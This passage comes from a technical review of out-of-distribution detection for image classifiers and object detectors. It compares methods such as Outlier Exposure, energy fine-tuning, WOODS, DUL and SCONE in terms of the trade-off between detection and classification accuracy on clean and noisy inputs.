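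The detection gain varies just as much. In Hendrycks and colleagues' results for a CIFAR-100 network, AUROC against house numbers rose from 71.4% to 86.9%. Against CIFAR-10, whose classes are different but similar, it rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. For a network trained on 365 kinds of scene, AUROC against 69 other kinds rose only from 61.5% to 63.1%. An operator who mainly expects near-OOD inputs may therefore lose accuracy and improve detection very little.

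### Outliers that belong to known classes

Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images themselves from their outlier set, but other photographs of the same classes could remain. Training on a web photograph of a dog as an outlier may then make the network less confident when it classifies dogs. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so more web photographs show something from one of its classes. That may be why CIFAR-100 loses more accuracy, though neither paper tests this.

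How much harm an overlap does depends on the form of the detection loss. Consider a type of image that is equally common among the ID images and the outliers, after weighting the outliers by λ. Suppose it is a dog 70% of the time and a cat 30% of the time when it is ID, and that these are the only two classes. A network that minimized the total loss exactly would give these probabilities:

| Training | Dog | Cat | Unknown |
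|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 0.70 | 0.30 | – |
| Outliers with an even target | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
| Outliers as an extra class | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The even target adds the same amount to every class before the probabilities are rescaled, so the order of the classes doesn't change. But it narrows the gap between them, and with limited training data a narrower gap means more mistakes. An extra "unknown" class competes with the known ones, and here the dog is labelled "unknown" as a result. Picking the most probable known class would restore the "dog" label. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried an extra class and found that it detected less well than the even target.

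Techapanurak and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-100 training images with noise, blur and similar effects, and used all the corrupted copies as outliers. Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 76.6%. Many of these outliers overlapped with the normal classes because they were only mildly corrupted and still clearly showed their class, so the network was learning to be unsure about images it should have recognized.

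They then replaced the even target with a graded one. For each type and strength of corruption, they measured how often an ordinary network still got the label right. If it was right 60% of the time, the target gave the true class a probability of 0.6 and shared the remaining 0.4 evenly among the other classes. With these targets, accuracy was 79.21%, against 79.28% for standard training, and average FPR95 fell from 74.8% to 14.0%. The improvement in detection was uneven, with a standard deviation of 27 points across test sets and runs. Because the graded targets removed nearly all of the accuracy loss, much of that loss in this case came from giving the wrong targets to familiar images, and rather little from training the network to detect unfamiliar ones.

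### Energy fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues trained the energy score directly. Their detection loss uses two margins, m_in and m_out. It is the average over ID images of

max(0, E(x) − m_in)²

plus the average over outliers of

max(0, m_out − E(x))²

ID images should have low energy, so the first part of the loss penalizes those above m_in, and the second part penalizes outliers below m_out. With m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, an ID image at −20 adds 9 to the average in the first part, and an outlier at −7 adds 4 to the average in the second. An ID image at −25 adds nothing. The paper's text lists candidate values of −3 to −7 for m_in and −15 to −27 for m_out, but the two lists must have been swapped, since otherwise the loss would leave no gap between the groups.

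The energy loss should interfere less with classification than a uniform target does. Adding the same constant to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not its softmax probabilities, so a network could in principle satisfy the energy loss without changing how it classifies any image. In practice, the network has to produce this shift with the same layers it uses to classify, so some interference is possible.

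Liu and colleagues used the same outliers as Hendrycks and colleagues and ten passes of fine-tuning, with λ = 0.1. They averaged FPR95 over six OOD sets:

| Training data | Method | ID accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No fine-tuning, energy score | 94.84% | 33.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier Exposure | 94.68% | 8.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy fine-tuning | 95.13% | 3.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | No fine-tuning, energy score | 75.96% | 73.60% |
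| CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 75.70% | 58.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy fine-tuning | 75.42% | 47.55% |

On CIFAR-10, energy fine-tuning is more accurate than Outlier Exposure and detects better. (The paper's text gives energy fine-tuning's accuracy as 95.02%, which doesn't change the ranking.) On CIFAR-100 it detects better but is slightly less accurate, so neither method dominates the other. The accuracy differences are all small, and some are about the size of the variation that Techapanurak and colleagues saw between training runs. Liu and colleagues picked the margins that gave the best FPR95 on validation data, rather than the best accuracy. The six test sets contain textures, house numbers and scenes, so these results are only weak evidence about near-OOD inputs.

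### Capping the classification loss

With a weighted sum, nobody knows what a given λ will cost until the training run is over. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, made the acceptable cost an input to the training. Their method, WOODS, asks for the lowest possible share of OOD inputs accepted, subject to two limits:

- the detector rejects at most a share α of ID inputs
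- the classifier's error is at most τ, a level they set at or near what a classifier could reach without any detection task

Minimizing the detection loss under a limit on the classification loss can also reach compromises that minimizing a weighted sum misses. Suppose training could end in three states, with classification and detection losses of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). If λ is the weight on the detection loss, the middle state has the lowest sum only when 0.6 + 0.6λ is below both λ and 1. That would require λ to be both above 1.5 and below 0.67, which is impossible. With a limit of 0.7 on the classification loss, only the first two states are allowed, and the middle state has the lower detection loss.

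WOODS also doesn't need a clean set of outliers. It uses unlabelled "wild" data, the mixture of ID and OOD inputs that a deployed classifier receives anyway, and minimizes the share of this mixture that the detector accepts. The limit α makes this work. Suppose 10% of the wild inputs are OOD and the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. It then accepts 95.5% of the mixture if it accepts every OOD input and 85.5% if it rejects them all. Rejecting more ID inputs would also lower this share, but the limit prevents that. Once the detector reaches the limit, training can lower the share further only by rejecting more OOD inputs.

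This approach handles overlap because it is designed for mixtures that contain familiar images. It needs more data when OOD inputs are rare. For two classes, Katz-Samuels and colleagues derive a bound on detection error that grows in proportion to 1/π, where π is the OOD share of the mixture. On CIFAR-100, they report an average FPR95 48.10 points lower than that of a strong baseline trained on ID data alone, and 7.36 points lower than that of Outlier Exposure.

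A count of errors has no useful gradient, so the training instead limits the average classification loss on the training data, which does not guarantee accuracy on new images. The augmented Lagrangian method enforces the limits by adding a penalty that grows when the network breaks one. When the classification loss is well below its limit, τ, the penalty's gradient is zero and does not keep the loss from rising. If τ is set high, the network can therefore lose accuracy until the loss approaches τ.

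The method also has more settings to tune than a weighted sum, as *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) notes in its evaluation on photographs of plant diseases. The paper calls the use of wild data the most realistic assumption among the methods it compares, but it had to assemble its own wild data artificially by mixing held-out plant photographs with images of other things from ImageNet-O.

### Training for detection without outliers

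Logit normalization, a method from 2022, changes only the classification loss. Ordinary cross-entropy rewards large logits even after the label is right. With two classes and logits of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31, and doubling both logits lowers it to 0.13 without changing the prediction. Training therefore keeps inflating the logits, and the network becomes overconfident on all kinds of input. Logit normalization divides the logits by their overall length ‖f‖ and a constant τ before the softmax:

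L = −log [ exp(f_y / (τ‖f‖)) / Σ_j exp(f_j / (τ‖f‖)) ]

Here y is the correct class, and τ is a temperature, unrelated to the limit in WOODS. Scaling up all the logits no longer lowers the loss, so the network can lower it only by changing their proportions. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number can't change the predicted label, so any change in accuracy comes from the network learning different features. The method suits the softmax score better than the energy score because training no longer controls the size of the logits.

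PixMix, also from 2022, mixes training images with fractals and other intricate pictures. The paper evaluates the method on several safety measures, including robustness to corrupted and adversarial images, calibration (whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy) and anomaly detection. Because earlier techniques had often improved one measure at the expense of another, the paper compares methods in Pareto terms, and it describes PixMix as near Pareto-optimal.

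Features that are better for detection can be worse for learning new classes later. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, studied neural collapse, the tendency of a network's late layers to map all images of a class to nearly the same point. The tight clusters leave room between classes where OOD images can stand out, but collapse also discards details that would help tell new classes apart. Within one network, layers with more collapse were better at detection and worse at transfer. They measured transfer by training a small classifier on each layer's features to recognize the new classes.

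Their solution gives each aim its own layers. In the main part of the network, the encoder, they add a loss that pushes each image's features away from those of its nearest neighbour in the batch. This is the weighted sum again, with the extra term protecting transfer. After the encoder come two layers with fixed weights that encourage collapse, and the detection score comes from the end of the network. The results are for ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and average over eight OOD sets:

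| Network | ID error | Transfer error | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, standard | 12.18% | 49.54% | 94.92% |
| VGG17, with control | 12.62% | 41.85% | 65.10% |
| ResNet18, standard | 15.38% | 49.42% | 97.40% |
| ResNet18, with control | 16.14% | 47.72% | 69.70% |
| ViT-Tiny, standard | 31.78% | 52.68% | 90.17% |
| ViT-Tiny, with control | 32.04% | 52.63% | 83.16% |

All three networks lose between 0.3 and 0.8 points of ID accuracy and improve at detection and transfer, though ViT-Tiny's transfer hardly changes. The detection gains start from a very low base, because the standard networks' FPR95 was close to the 95% that a score ignoring the image would get. Neural collapse can't fully explain these gains, since ViT-Tiny's FPR95 fell by seven points even though the layers used for detection were slightly less collapsed than those of the standard network.

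### An "unknown" class on the road

A street scene can contain both known and unknown objects. An object detector has to draw a box around each object and name it, but it usually treats anything outside its classes as background. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add unlikely objects, such as penguins and sofas, to driving photographs. They put some on empty road and others in place of real cars, bicycles and other vehicles. They then fine-tuned a detector with these objects as an extra class.

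The usual measure here is average precision (AP), the area under the curve of precision against recall for one class, averaged over stricter and looser standards for how well a box must fit. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over classes. With the extra class, mAP on the seven known classes fell from 40.8 to 38.8:

| Class | Labelled objects in original data | Share painted over | AP before | AP after | Loss |
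|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 46,745 | 18% | 58.3 | 57.1 | 1.2 |
| Pedestrian | 32,210 | 0% | 42.3 | 41.4 | 0.9 |
| Truck | 8,029 | 33% | 42.8 | 40.6 | 2.2 |
| Motorcycle | 3,406 | 23% | 47.3 | 44.9 | 2.4 |
| Bicycle | 2,285 | 37% | 35.8 | 32.3 | 3.5 |
| Bus | 1,987 | 0% | 42.4 | 41.7 | 0.7 |
| Trailer | 636 | 33% | 16.6 | 13.4 | 3.2 |

Ilyas and colleagues say accuracy falls because the extra class competes with the known classes for predictions and because painting over real objects leaves fewer examples to learn from. They didn't separate the two causes experimentally, but the table allows a rough estimate. Buses and pedestrians kept all their examples and lost 0.7 and 0.9 points, which suggests that competition lowers accuracy by a little under one point. The rest of the loss, more than two and a half points for bicycles, would then come from the missing examples. Rarity alone doesn't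 explain the larger losses, because buses are rarer than bicycles and lost the least. If this is right, much of the loss is avoidable. A simple test would be to paint only on empty road, or to avoid painting over bicycles and trailers as well as buses.

The average drop of two points hides most of the difference between classes. AP fell by almost a fifth for trailers and by about a fiftieth for cars. The mean gives all seven classes equal weight. If each class were weighted by its number of objects, as in ordinary accuracy, the drop would shrink to about 1.3 points, and trailers would have almost no effect on it. For a driving system, the rarity of bicycles hardly makes a loss on them less serious. Any claim that a detector preserves accuracy should therefore include figures for each class.

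Overlap was a problem here too. The generator was supposed to replace 9,952 cars, but it turned 1,307 of them into other cars. With those labelled as unknown, AP for cars was 51.0. Restoring the original images raised it to 54.7.

Ilyas and colleagues also varied the share of the painted images that they used, with the total number of images fixed. This traces a curve much like the one for λ. The last three columns give AP for unknown objects on three sets of real road photographs:

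| Outlier images used | mAP, known classes | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.4 | 12.0 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| 25% | 40.0 | 46.4 | 26.1 | 29.9 |
| 50% | 39.9 | 48.2 | 26.2 | 30.4 |
| 70% | 39.2 | 48.1 | 25.5 | 31.0 |
| 100% | 38.7 | 48.7 | 26.0 | 32.2 |

Training with a quarter of the outliers gives over 90% of the gain on every set and lowers mAP by 0.4 points, compared with 1.7 for all of them. The length of training also affects the trade-off. Between the first and fourth pass of fine-tuning, mAP on known classes rose from about 34 to 41, while AP on LostAndFound fell from 36.1 to 27.5. Comparing two methods of this kind therefore requires checking that their training stopped at comparable points.

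### A separate detector and its price

An operator who can't accept any of these losses in accuracy can leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network to detect. The second network's classification accuracy doesn't matter, so its developers can raise λ as long as doing so improves detection. They probably shouldn't drop the classification loss altogether, since Katz-Samuels and colleagues conjecture that training the detector to classify well also keeps it from overfitting.

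Training the detector takes fairly little compute if it starts as a copy of the classifier. In Liu and colleagues' setup, each fine-tuning step handles 128 ID images and 256 outliers, so ten passes over the ID data process as many images as thirty ordinary passes. Hendrycks and colleagues initially trained their CIFAR networks for 100 passes, so the detector would add about 30% to the training compute, not including the work of collecting and checking the outliers.

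A second ResNet-50 doubles the computation and adds about 25 million weights, or about 100 megabytes at standard precision. The operator can save some computation by running the detector first and classifying only the images it accepts, but most images in normal use are ID and need both networks. The two networks could also share their early layers. If only the fourth block and the final layer were separate, the extra computation would be about 20%, as for an edit at the end of the third block. The shared layers would have to stay frozen while the detector is trained so that the classifier's labels don't change, which may limit how much detection improves.

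The outlier training set also needs updating when the classifier gains a class. Someone has to remove examples of that class from the set before retraining the detector, or the detector will keep rejecting the new class as unknown.

A small add-on takes less compute than a whole network, but it may miss too many unknown objects. Ilyas and colleagues tested VOS, which attaches a scoring branch to an object detector and trains it with artificial outliers. Accuracy on the known classes hardly changed, with an mAP of 42.0 against 42.2 without VOS. But the branch can score only the boxes that the detector proposes, and a detector trained on known classes proposes few boxes around anything else. On RoadObstacle, VOS found 16 of 557 unknown objects, while the detector with the extra class found 474 at an mAP of 40.6. A separate detector for street scenes would have to find the objects itself, so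 it would be a full second object detector.

Whether doubling the computation is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy it saves. It would be hard to justify for the CIFAR-10 network that made 11 more mistakes in 10,000 images. It is easier to justify for a loss of 2.7 points on CIFAR-100 or 3.5 points on bicycles, though better outliers may recover much of that loss with less computation.

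## Accuracy on noisy inputs, a loss that clean tests miss

Nearly all the accuracy figures so far come from clean test images, on which training with outliers often lowers accuracy very little. A deployed classifier must also label known objects in images affected by fog, blur and sensor noise. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues behind OpenOOD v1.5.) An ordinary network labelled 87.35% of the noisy images correctly, but only 72.57% after fine-tuning with Outlier Exposure. On clean images, accuracy fell only from 96.11% to 96.04%, a loss of seven correct labels in 10,000.

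The noise is a covariate shift because it changes the inputs but not their classes. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a driving system trained in sunshine. The system should still recognize a car in the snow, but it should reject a deer if it has no deer class. Both papers call accuracy on inputs like the snowy car "OOD accuracy", which is confusing because the classes of these inputs are known. Here, *shifted accuracy* means the share of such inputs that the classifier labels correctly, before any rejection.

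A detector can fail on the snowy car by making the classifier mislabel it or by rejecting it. Post-hoc methods that take the label from the unmodified network can only fail by rejecting the car, while training with outliers can cause either failure.

### How much accuracy goes under noise

Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and used shrunken ImageNet photographs as outliers. The noise was Gaussian, meaning a random change to each pixel. FPR95 is an average over six OOD sets of house numbers, textures and scenes, and all figures are percentages:

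| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 noisy | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 noisy | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, softmax score | 96.11 | 87.35 | 41.96 | 80.99 | 55.95 | 74.63 |
| No outliers, energy score | 96.11 | 87.35 | 32.45 | 80.99 | 55.95 | 67.42 |
| Outlier Exposure | 96.04 | 72.57 | 6.63 | 80.21 | 45.48 | 22.29 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 96.10 | 79.03 | 3.61 | 80.53 | 48.14 | 13.47 |
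| POEM | 94.32 | 78.89 | 3.32 | 78.15 | 42.18 | 9.89 |
| Prior network | 95.69 | 85.52 | 4.28 | 78.90 | 50.14 | 18.36 |
| WOODS | 96.01 | 80.14 | 7.12 | 80.69 | 54.38 | 38.15 |
| SCONE | 95.96 | 78.80 | 7.02 | 80.80 | 56.73 | 47.60 |
| DUL | 96.02 | 88.01 | 5.89 | 81.30 | 56.27 | 12.49 |

POEM trains on the outliers expected to be most informative, and the prior network is a Bayesian method. SCONE is Bai and colleagues' method, and DUL is Zhang, Feng and colleagues' own.

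The loss depends heavily on the type of corruption. On a standard set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with much stronger noise than in the table, Outlier Exposure raised the error from 42% to 82% for images distorted as if by frosted glass. The error rose only from 9.6% to 11.4% for fog and fell slightly for low contrast.

The error on noisy inputs also depends on the choice of outliers. Energy fine-tuning with outliers from TIN-597, a set of 597 ImageNet classes, raised the error on JPEG-compressed images from 19% to 51%, whereas the error with the first outlier set was only 23%. One possible explanation is that the TIN-597 images contain compression traces that CIFAR images lack, so the network learned to treat those traces as a sign of an outlier.

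A small weight on the detection loss already brings most of the gain in detection. In a separate set of runs, a weight of 0.0005 cut Outlier Exposure's FPR95 from 35.15% to 8.36% and raised the error on noisy images from 9.55% to 13.58%. Raising the weight a thousandfold, to the usual 0.5, lowered FPR95 only to 5.60% and raised the error to 18.53%. (The table implies an error of 27.43% at the same weight, so the exact sizes are uncertain.)

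Training with outliers changed shifted accuracy much less on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Shifted accuracy was 74.84% without outliers and between 73.31% and 74.98% for the five earlier outlier-trained methods tested there. Detection barely improved either. The best of the five had an FPR95 of 51.71%, compared with 51.94% for the energy score on the ordinary network. The large losses in shifted accuracy therefore come from the CIFAR experiments, where the gains in detection were also large.

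### The sensitive-robust dilemma

Zhang, Feng and colleagues call the conflict the "sensitive-robust" dilemma: a detector should be sensitive to new classes, while a classifier should be robust to new appearances. Their theorem concerns L_det, the detection loss of Outlier Exposure, which reaches its minimum of log K when the predictions over the K classes are even. For any classifier f,

GError(f) ≥ C − √2 · E[√(L_det(f) − log K)] − 2d

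GError is the average cross-entropy on shifted images, the expectation E is over OOD images, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the trained weights. The last term, d, measures how differently networks of this design can treat the two groups. It is the largest amount by which the average difference between two such networks' predictions on shifted images can exceed their average difference on OOD images.

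The proof has three steps:

1. If the detection loss is close to log K, the predictions on OOD images must be close to even. This follows from Pinsker's inequality.
2. If d is small, predictions that are close to even on OOD images must also be fairly close to even on shifted images.
3. Shifted images have a correct label, so an even prediction has a high cross-entropy on them.

The theorem is correct but weak. With ten classes and unambiguous labels, C is at most 0.8, while a network that gave every class 10% would have a cross-entropy of 2.30. d can be as large as 1, but at 0.4 the bound has already fallen to zero, which every network satisfies. Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue that d is limited because OOD images are diverse and some closely resemble known classes. But d compares averages over whole distributions, so a few lookalikes don't make it small. A flexible network that can tell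 noisy animals from house numbers could have a d close to 1.

The theorem also doesn't address accuracy directly. A network that gives a noisy image of a dog a probability of 0.19 for "dog" and 0.09 for each of nine other classes still classifies it correctly, despite the high cross-entropy. The narrow gap between classes makes errors more likely, but that step isn't in the proof. Good detection also doesn't require evenly spread predictions. A detector that gives every known image a top probability of 0.99 and every unknown one 0.6 separates them perfectly, and the bound is then negative.

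The inequality holds for any classifier, but it explains an accuracy loss only in classifiers that make nearly even predictions on OOD images, as Outlier Exposure trains them to do. For energy fine-tuning, the paper argues informally that the energy loss lowers an outlier's logits in proportion to their softmax probabilities, so the largest logit falls the most and the prediction becomes more even. Zhang, Feng and colleagues say their analysis doesn't directly apply to detectors with a separate output branch.

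Their measurements only partly support the argument about energy. They measured the entropy of predictions on shifted images, which is 0 for a fully confident prediction and 4.61 for one spread evenly over 100 classes. On CIFAR-100, energy fine-tuning with the ImageNet outliers raised entropy from 0.92 to 3.39, and accuracy on these images fell by 7.8 points. With TIN-597 as the outlier set, entropy rose only to 1.15, but accuracy still fell by 6 points. Much of the accuracy loss must have another cause, perhaps damage to the features.

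### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

Decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL) is meant to make a network flag an outlier without making its class prediction less certain. The network outputs a positive number α_k for each class. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class k is its average under this distribution, which equals α_k divided by the sum of all the α's.

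Suppose there are two classes. Outputs of (90, 10) and (9, 1) both predict the first class with a probability of 0.9, so their *overall uncertainty* is the same. But the standard deviation of that probability is 0.03 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. This spread is the *distributional uncertainty*, and DUL uses it as the detection score. DUL starts from a trained classifier and minimizes

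L_cls + λ max(0, h_0 + m − h) + γ KL(p ‖ p_0)

The second and third terms apply to outliers. An outlier's distributional uncertainty is h, its value before fine-tuning is h_0, and the required increase is m. KL measures how far the class probabilities p have moved from their original values, p_0. DUL therefore trains the network to increase its uncertainty about these probabilities without changing them.

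The KL term accounts for much of the gain in shifted accuracy. Adding it to energy fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 raised shifted accuracy from 79.03% to 87.45%, but also raised FPR95 from 3.61% to 6.17% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points. Adding it to Outlier Exposure raised shifted accuracy to 87.41%, but FPR95 rose from 6.63% to 29.56%, likely because Outlier Exposure flattens the same predictions that the KL term preserves.

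The comparison between DUL and the ordinary network largely supports the claim of no trade-off. On CIFAR-10, DUL lowers FPR95 from 41.96% to 5.89%, and the changes in clean and shifted accuracy are about the size of the variation between runs. The average error over 15 types of corruption is 23.71%, compared with 23.64% without outliers. On ImageNet-200, DUL is slightly better than the ordinary network on all three measures.

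Some trade-off remains between DUL and other detectors. On CIFAR-10, energy fine-tuning, POEM and the prior network all accept fewer OOD inputs than DUL, so an operator who wants the lowest FPR95 still has to give up shifted accuracy. But the trade-off is much more favorable than before. Choosing DUL over energy fine-tuning raises FPR95 by 2.3 points and shifted accuracy by 9 points.

There is little evidence on near-OOD inputs. The CIFAR tests contain none. On the two hardest ImageNet-200 sets, DUL's AUROC averages 83.6%. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues report 83.34% for the plain softmax score on the same two sets, using a separately trained network of the same type.

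### SCONE: learning from noisy and unknown images together

Bai and colleagues start from WOODS, which rejects as much of its wild data as its limits allow. If those data contain noisy images of known classes, it learns to reject them too. SCONE models the wild data as a mixture of three groups:

P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) P_in + π_c P_covariate + π_s P_semantic

Here π_c is the share of covariate-shifted images of known classes, and π_s is the share of images of new classes. SCONE adds a margin to WOODS by requiring ID images to have an energy below a negative number η, whereas WOODS only requires an energy below zero. This pushes the boundary of the accepted region away from the ID images and leaves room inside it for noisy ones.

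Bai and colleagues prove that this works for two classes under strong assumptions. Every shifted image must lie within a distance δ of an ID image of the same class in feature space, and the gap between the two logits must change by at most L per unit of distance. Training must also meet its limits perfectly. Under these assumptions, the network labels every shifted image correctly and accepts it if η is below −log 2 − Lδ/2. When Lδ = 4, for example, this bound is −2.69. An η below it forces the two logits of every ID image to differ by more than 4, so a shift that changes the gap by at most 4 can't reverse it.

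In the main experiment, half of the wild data were noisy CIFAR-10 images and a tenth were house numbers:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, energy score | 94.84% | 75.05% | 35.59% |
| Outlier Exposure on the wild data | 94.68% | 37.61% | 0.84% |
| WOODS (no margin) | 94.86% | 52.76% | 2.11% |
| SCONE, η = −2 | 95.00% | 58.47% | 3.19% |
| SCONE, η = −10 | 94.65% | 84.69% | 10.86% |
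| SCONE, η = −20 | 94.81% | 84.57% | 19.04% |

Clean accuracy barely changes across the table, while noisy accuracy ranges from 38% to 85%. SCONE at η = −10 has much better noisy accuracy and detection than the ordinary network, but it accepts five times as many OOD inputs as WOODS. With defocus blur instead of noise, the margin worsened detection, raising FPR95 by 10.3 points, and improved accuracy on the shifted inputs by only 0.1 points.

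An operator can choose η without labels by watching the share of wild data the detector rejects. With no margin, the detector rejected 58% of the data, close to the 60% that was noisy or unknown. At η = −10, the share dropped to 17%, a sign that the detector had begun to accept the noisy images.

Bai and colleagues also varied the share of noisy images in the wild data. With no noisy images, WOODS reached a shifted accuracy of 76.44% and an FPR95 of 1.18%, both better than the ordinary network's. Its shifted accuracy fell to 65.55% when a fifth of the wild data were noisy and to 52.76% when half were. So strong detection doesn't have to harm shifted accuracy. The harm here came from treating noisy known images as outliers. House numbers alone caused no harm because they were different enough from the known images. This was an easy case, however, because the OOD images in training and testing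 came from the same source.

These results also give context for SCONE's poor performance in the DUL comparison. Zhang, Feng and colleagues gave it no shifted images to train on, which removes its main advantage, and used a margin of 1, a value that made little difference in Bai and colleagues' tests. The comparison is fair for operators who can't collect shifted images, but those who can have more reason to consider SCONE, whose own results come from training on the same type of noise as the test.

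### Counting noisy images as familiar

Even if the classifier correctly labels a noisy image of a dog, the detector may reject it. Standard tests miss this because they compare OOD images only with clean ID ones. A higher detection score means an image is treated as more likely to be OOD, and DUL's score rises steadily with noise, from −21.2 on clean CIFAR-10 images to −14.6 at the strongest noise level. The rise is smaller than without DUL, but DUL may still reject many noisy images that it labels correctly.

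*Full-spectrum* evaluation tests for this by counting shifted images of known classes as ID. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues add three groups to the ImageNet test images: 10,000 corrupted images covering 15 types of corruption at five strengths, images in other styles, and a newly collected version of the test set. The OOD sets stay the same, so the results can be compared with the standard ones. Since AUROC is an average over pairs, a detector that scores 90% with clean images and 60% with shifted ones gets 75% if half of the ID images are shifted. Zhang and colleagues found that this setting is a significant challenge for all current approaches.

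*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), the benchmark that introduced the idea, shows why the standard test can mislead. Earlier methods were nearly perfect on a standard test with handwritten digits as the ID data, but did much worse once shifted digits also counted as ID. A score built only from low-level image statistics was also nearly perfect on the standard test. A detector can therefore do well on it by picking up differences in how the images look, without recognizing any new class.

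One weakness of full-spectrum evaluation is that it penalizes a detector for rejecting a noisy image even if the classifier would have mislabelled it. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) therefore separates *new-class detection*, which counts every shifted image of a known class as ID, from *failure detection*, which counts only those that the classifier labels correctly. The ordinary network in Zhang, Feng and colleagues' tests mislabelled 53% of the images with Gaussian noise in the standard corrupted CIFAR-10 set. Rejecting one of these mislabelled images would be an error in new-class detection but a success in failure detection.

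### Should a detector ever reject a known class?

Later work has mostly argued about this question. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) treats generalization and detection as fundamentally different goals that developers must choose between, and notes that a classifier that copes with mild shifts may suit many applications better than one that only flags them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) restates the dilemma and says a robust detector for such systems has to address it. *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), on learning from very few examples, concedes that its method may have to give up some detection to generalize better. None of the three replicates the DUL results above, which come from the group that designed DUL.

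*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) disputes that a model should generalize to every covariate shift. It describes shifts ranging from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, and argues that in high-risk settings a detector should flag inputs outside the conditions in which the model is reliable, whatever their class.

This objection seems right, so an operator has to decide which shifts the classifier should handle before measuring how well it does. The classifier's error rates are a reasonable guide. In the standard corrupted set, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network labels about 90% of foggy images correctly but only 47% of those with Gaussian noise. A detector that rejected most of the foggy images would therefore discard mostly correct labels. Rejecting most of the noisy images would mainly prevent mistakes if the detector picked out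 the mislabelled ones.

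## Whether a more accurate classifier detects better

Whether a more accurate classifier also detects better depends on what made it more accurate. Larger networks and more training data have tended to improve both accuracy and detection, but several popular training recipes raise accuracy by a few points and make many detectors much worse. An operator choosing a base model for a post-hoc detector, for example from the dozens of trained versions of ResNet-50, therefore can't rely on accuracy alone.

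### Studies in which accuracy and detection rise together

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained a small network on some of the classes in each of several image datasets and tested whether it could recognize the other classes as new. Across datasets and three training methods, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. Much of this correlation probably reflects differences between the datasets. In earlier published results, the softmax score had an AUROC of 97.8% on handwritten digits and 57.7% on Tiny ImageNet. Digits are easier both to classify and to recognize as new, so the correlation would be high even if accuracy made no difference to detection within any one dataset.

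They then compared different networks on ImageNet-1K. The unknown classes came from a larger version of ImageNet. Of these, 1,000 were close in meaning to the known classes and 1,000 were distant. The correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.88 for the close classes and 0.63 for the distant ones. Among ResNets alone, which differ mainly in depth, it was at least 0.99 for both. A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, didn't fit the trend, but its earlier training had included some of the supposedly unknown classes.

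Training the same small network better also improved both accuracy and detection. Vaze and colleagues trained it for longer, with stronger augmentation (random changes to the training images) and label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. The softmax score's AUROC on Tiny ImageNet rose to 82.7%, 25 points above the earlier published figure. ARPL + CS, a much more elaborate method, gained only 4.3 points from similar changes. Its average AUROC over six benchmarks was then within 0.03 points of the average from using the network's largest logit as the score. Papers in this field often leave out ID accuracy, so readers can't tell how much of a new detector's advantage comes from better classifier training.

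The theoretical argument that a more accurate classifier detects better relies on calibration, the match between confidence and actual accuracy. With unlimited data, minimizing cross-entropy produces a calibrated classifier, so a network with a lower test error should be closer to calibrated, and its low confidence should be a better sign of a new class. The last step is weak because calibration describes predictions on known classes only. A network can be perfectly calibrated on dogs and cats and still classify a tractor as a dog with high confidence.

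*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023), by Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, adapts the test to each model. It sorts the unknown classes from easy to hard by the model's average confidence on each, then tests the model on other images from those classes at increasing levels of difficulty. Level 5 holds the classes of median difficulty for that model, so two models may be tested on different classes at the same level. Krumpl and colleagues report that this study also found a positive correlation between accuracy and detection across many pre-trained networks when the softmax score was used for detection.

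By contrast, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found a negative correlation between accuracy and detection on large datasets. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to a narrow set of highly optimized models in experiments on Outlier Exposure, which left out the lower range of accuracy where the two measures rise together.

### One network, 56 training recipes

Most of these comparisons change the network, the data or both, and either can affect detection by itself. Krumpl and colleagues kept both fixed by using only ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-1K. Their 56 models are:

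- the standard model
- 15 from a series with adversarial training, which shows the network images altered to mislead it
- 22 with different augmentations
- 7 that first learned features by comparing images
- 10 with "improved" recipes that combine many techniques
- one whose filters kept their random starting values

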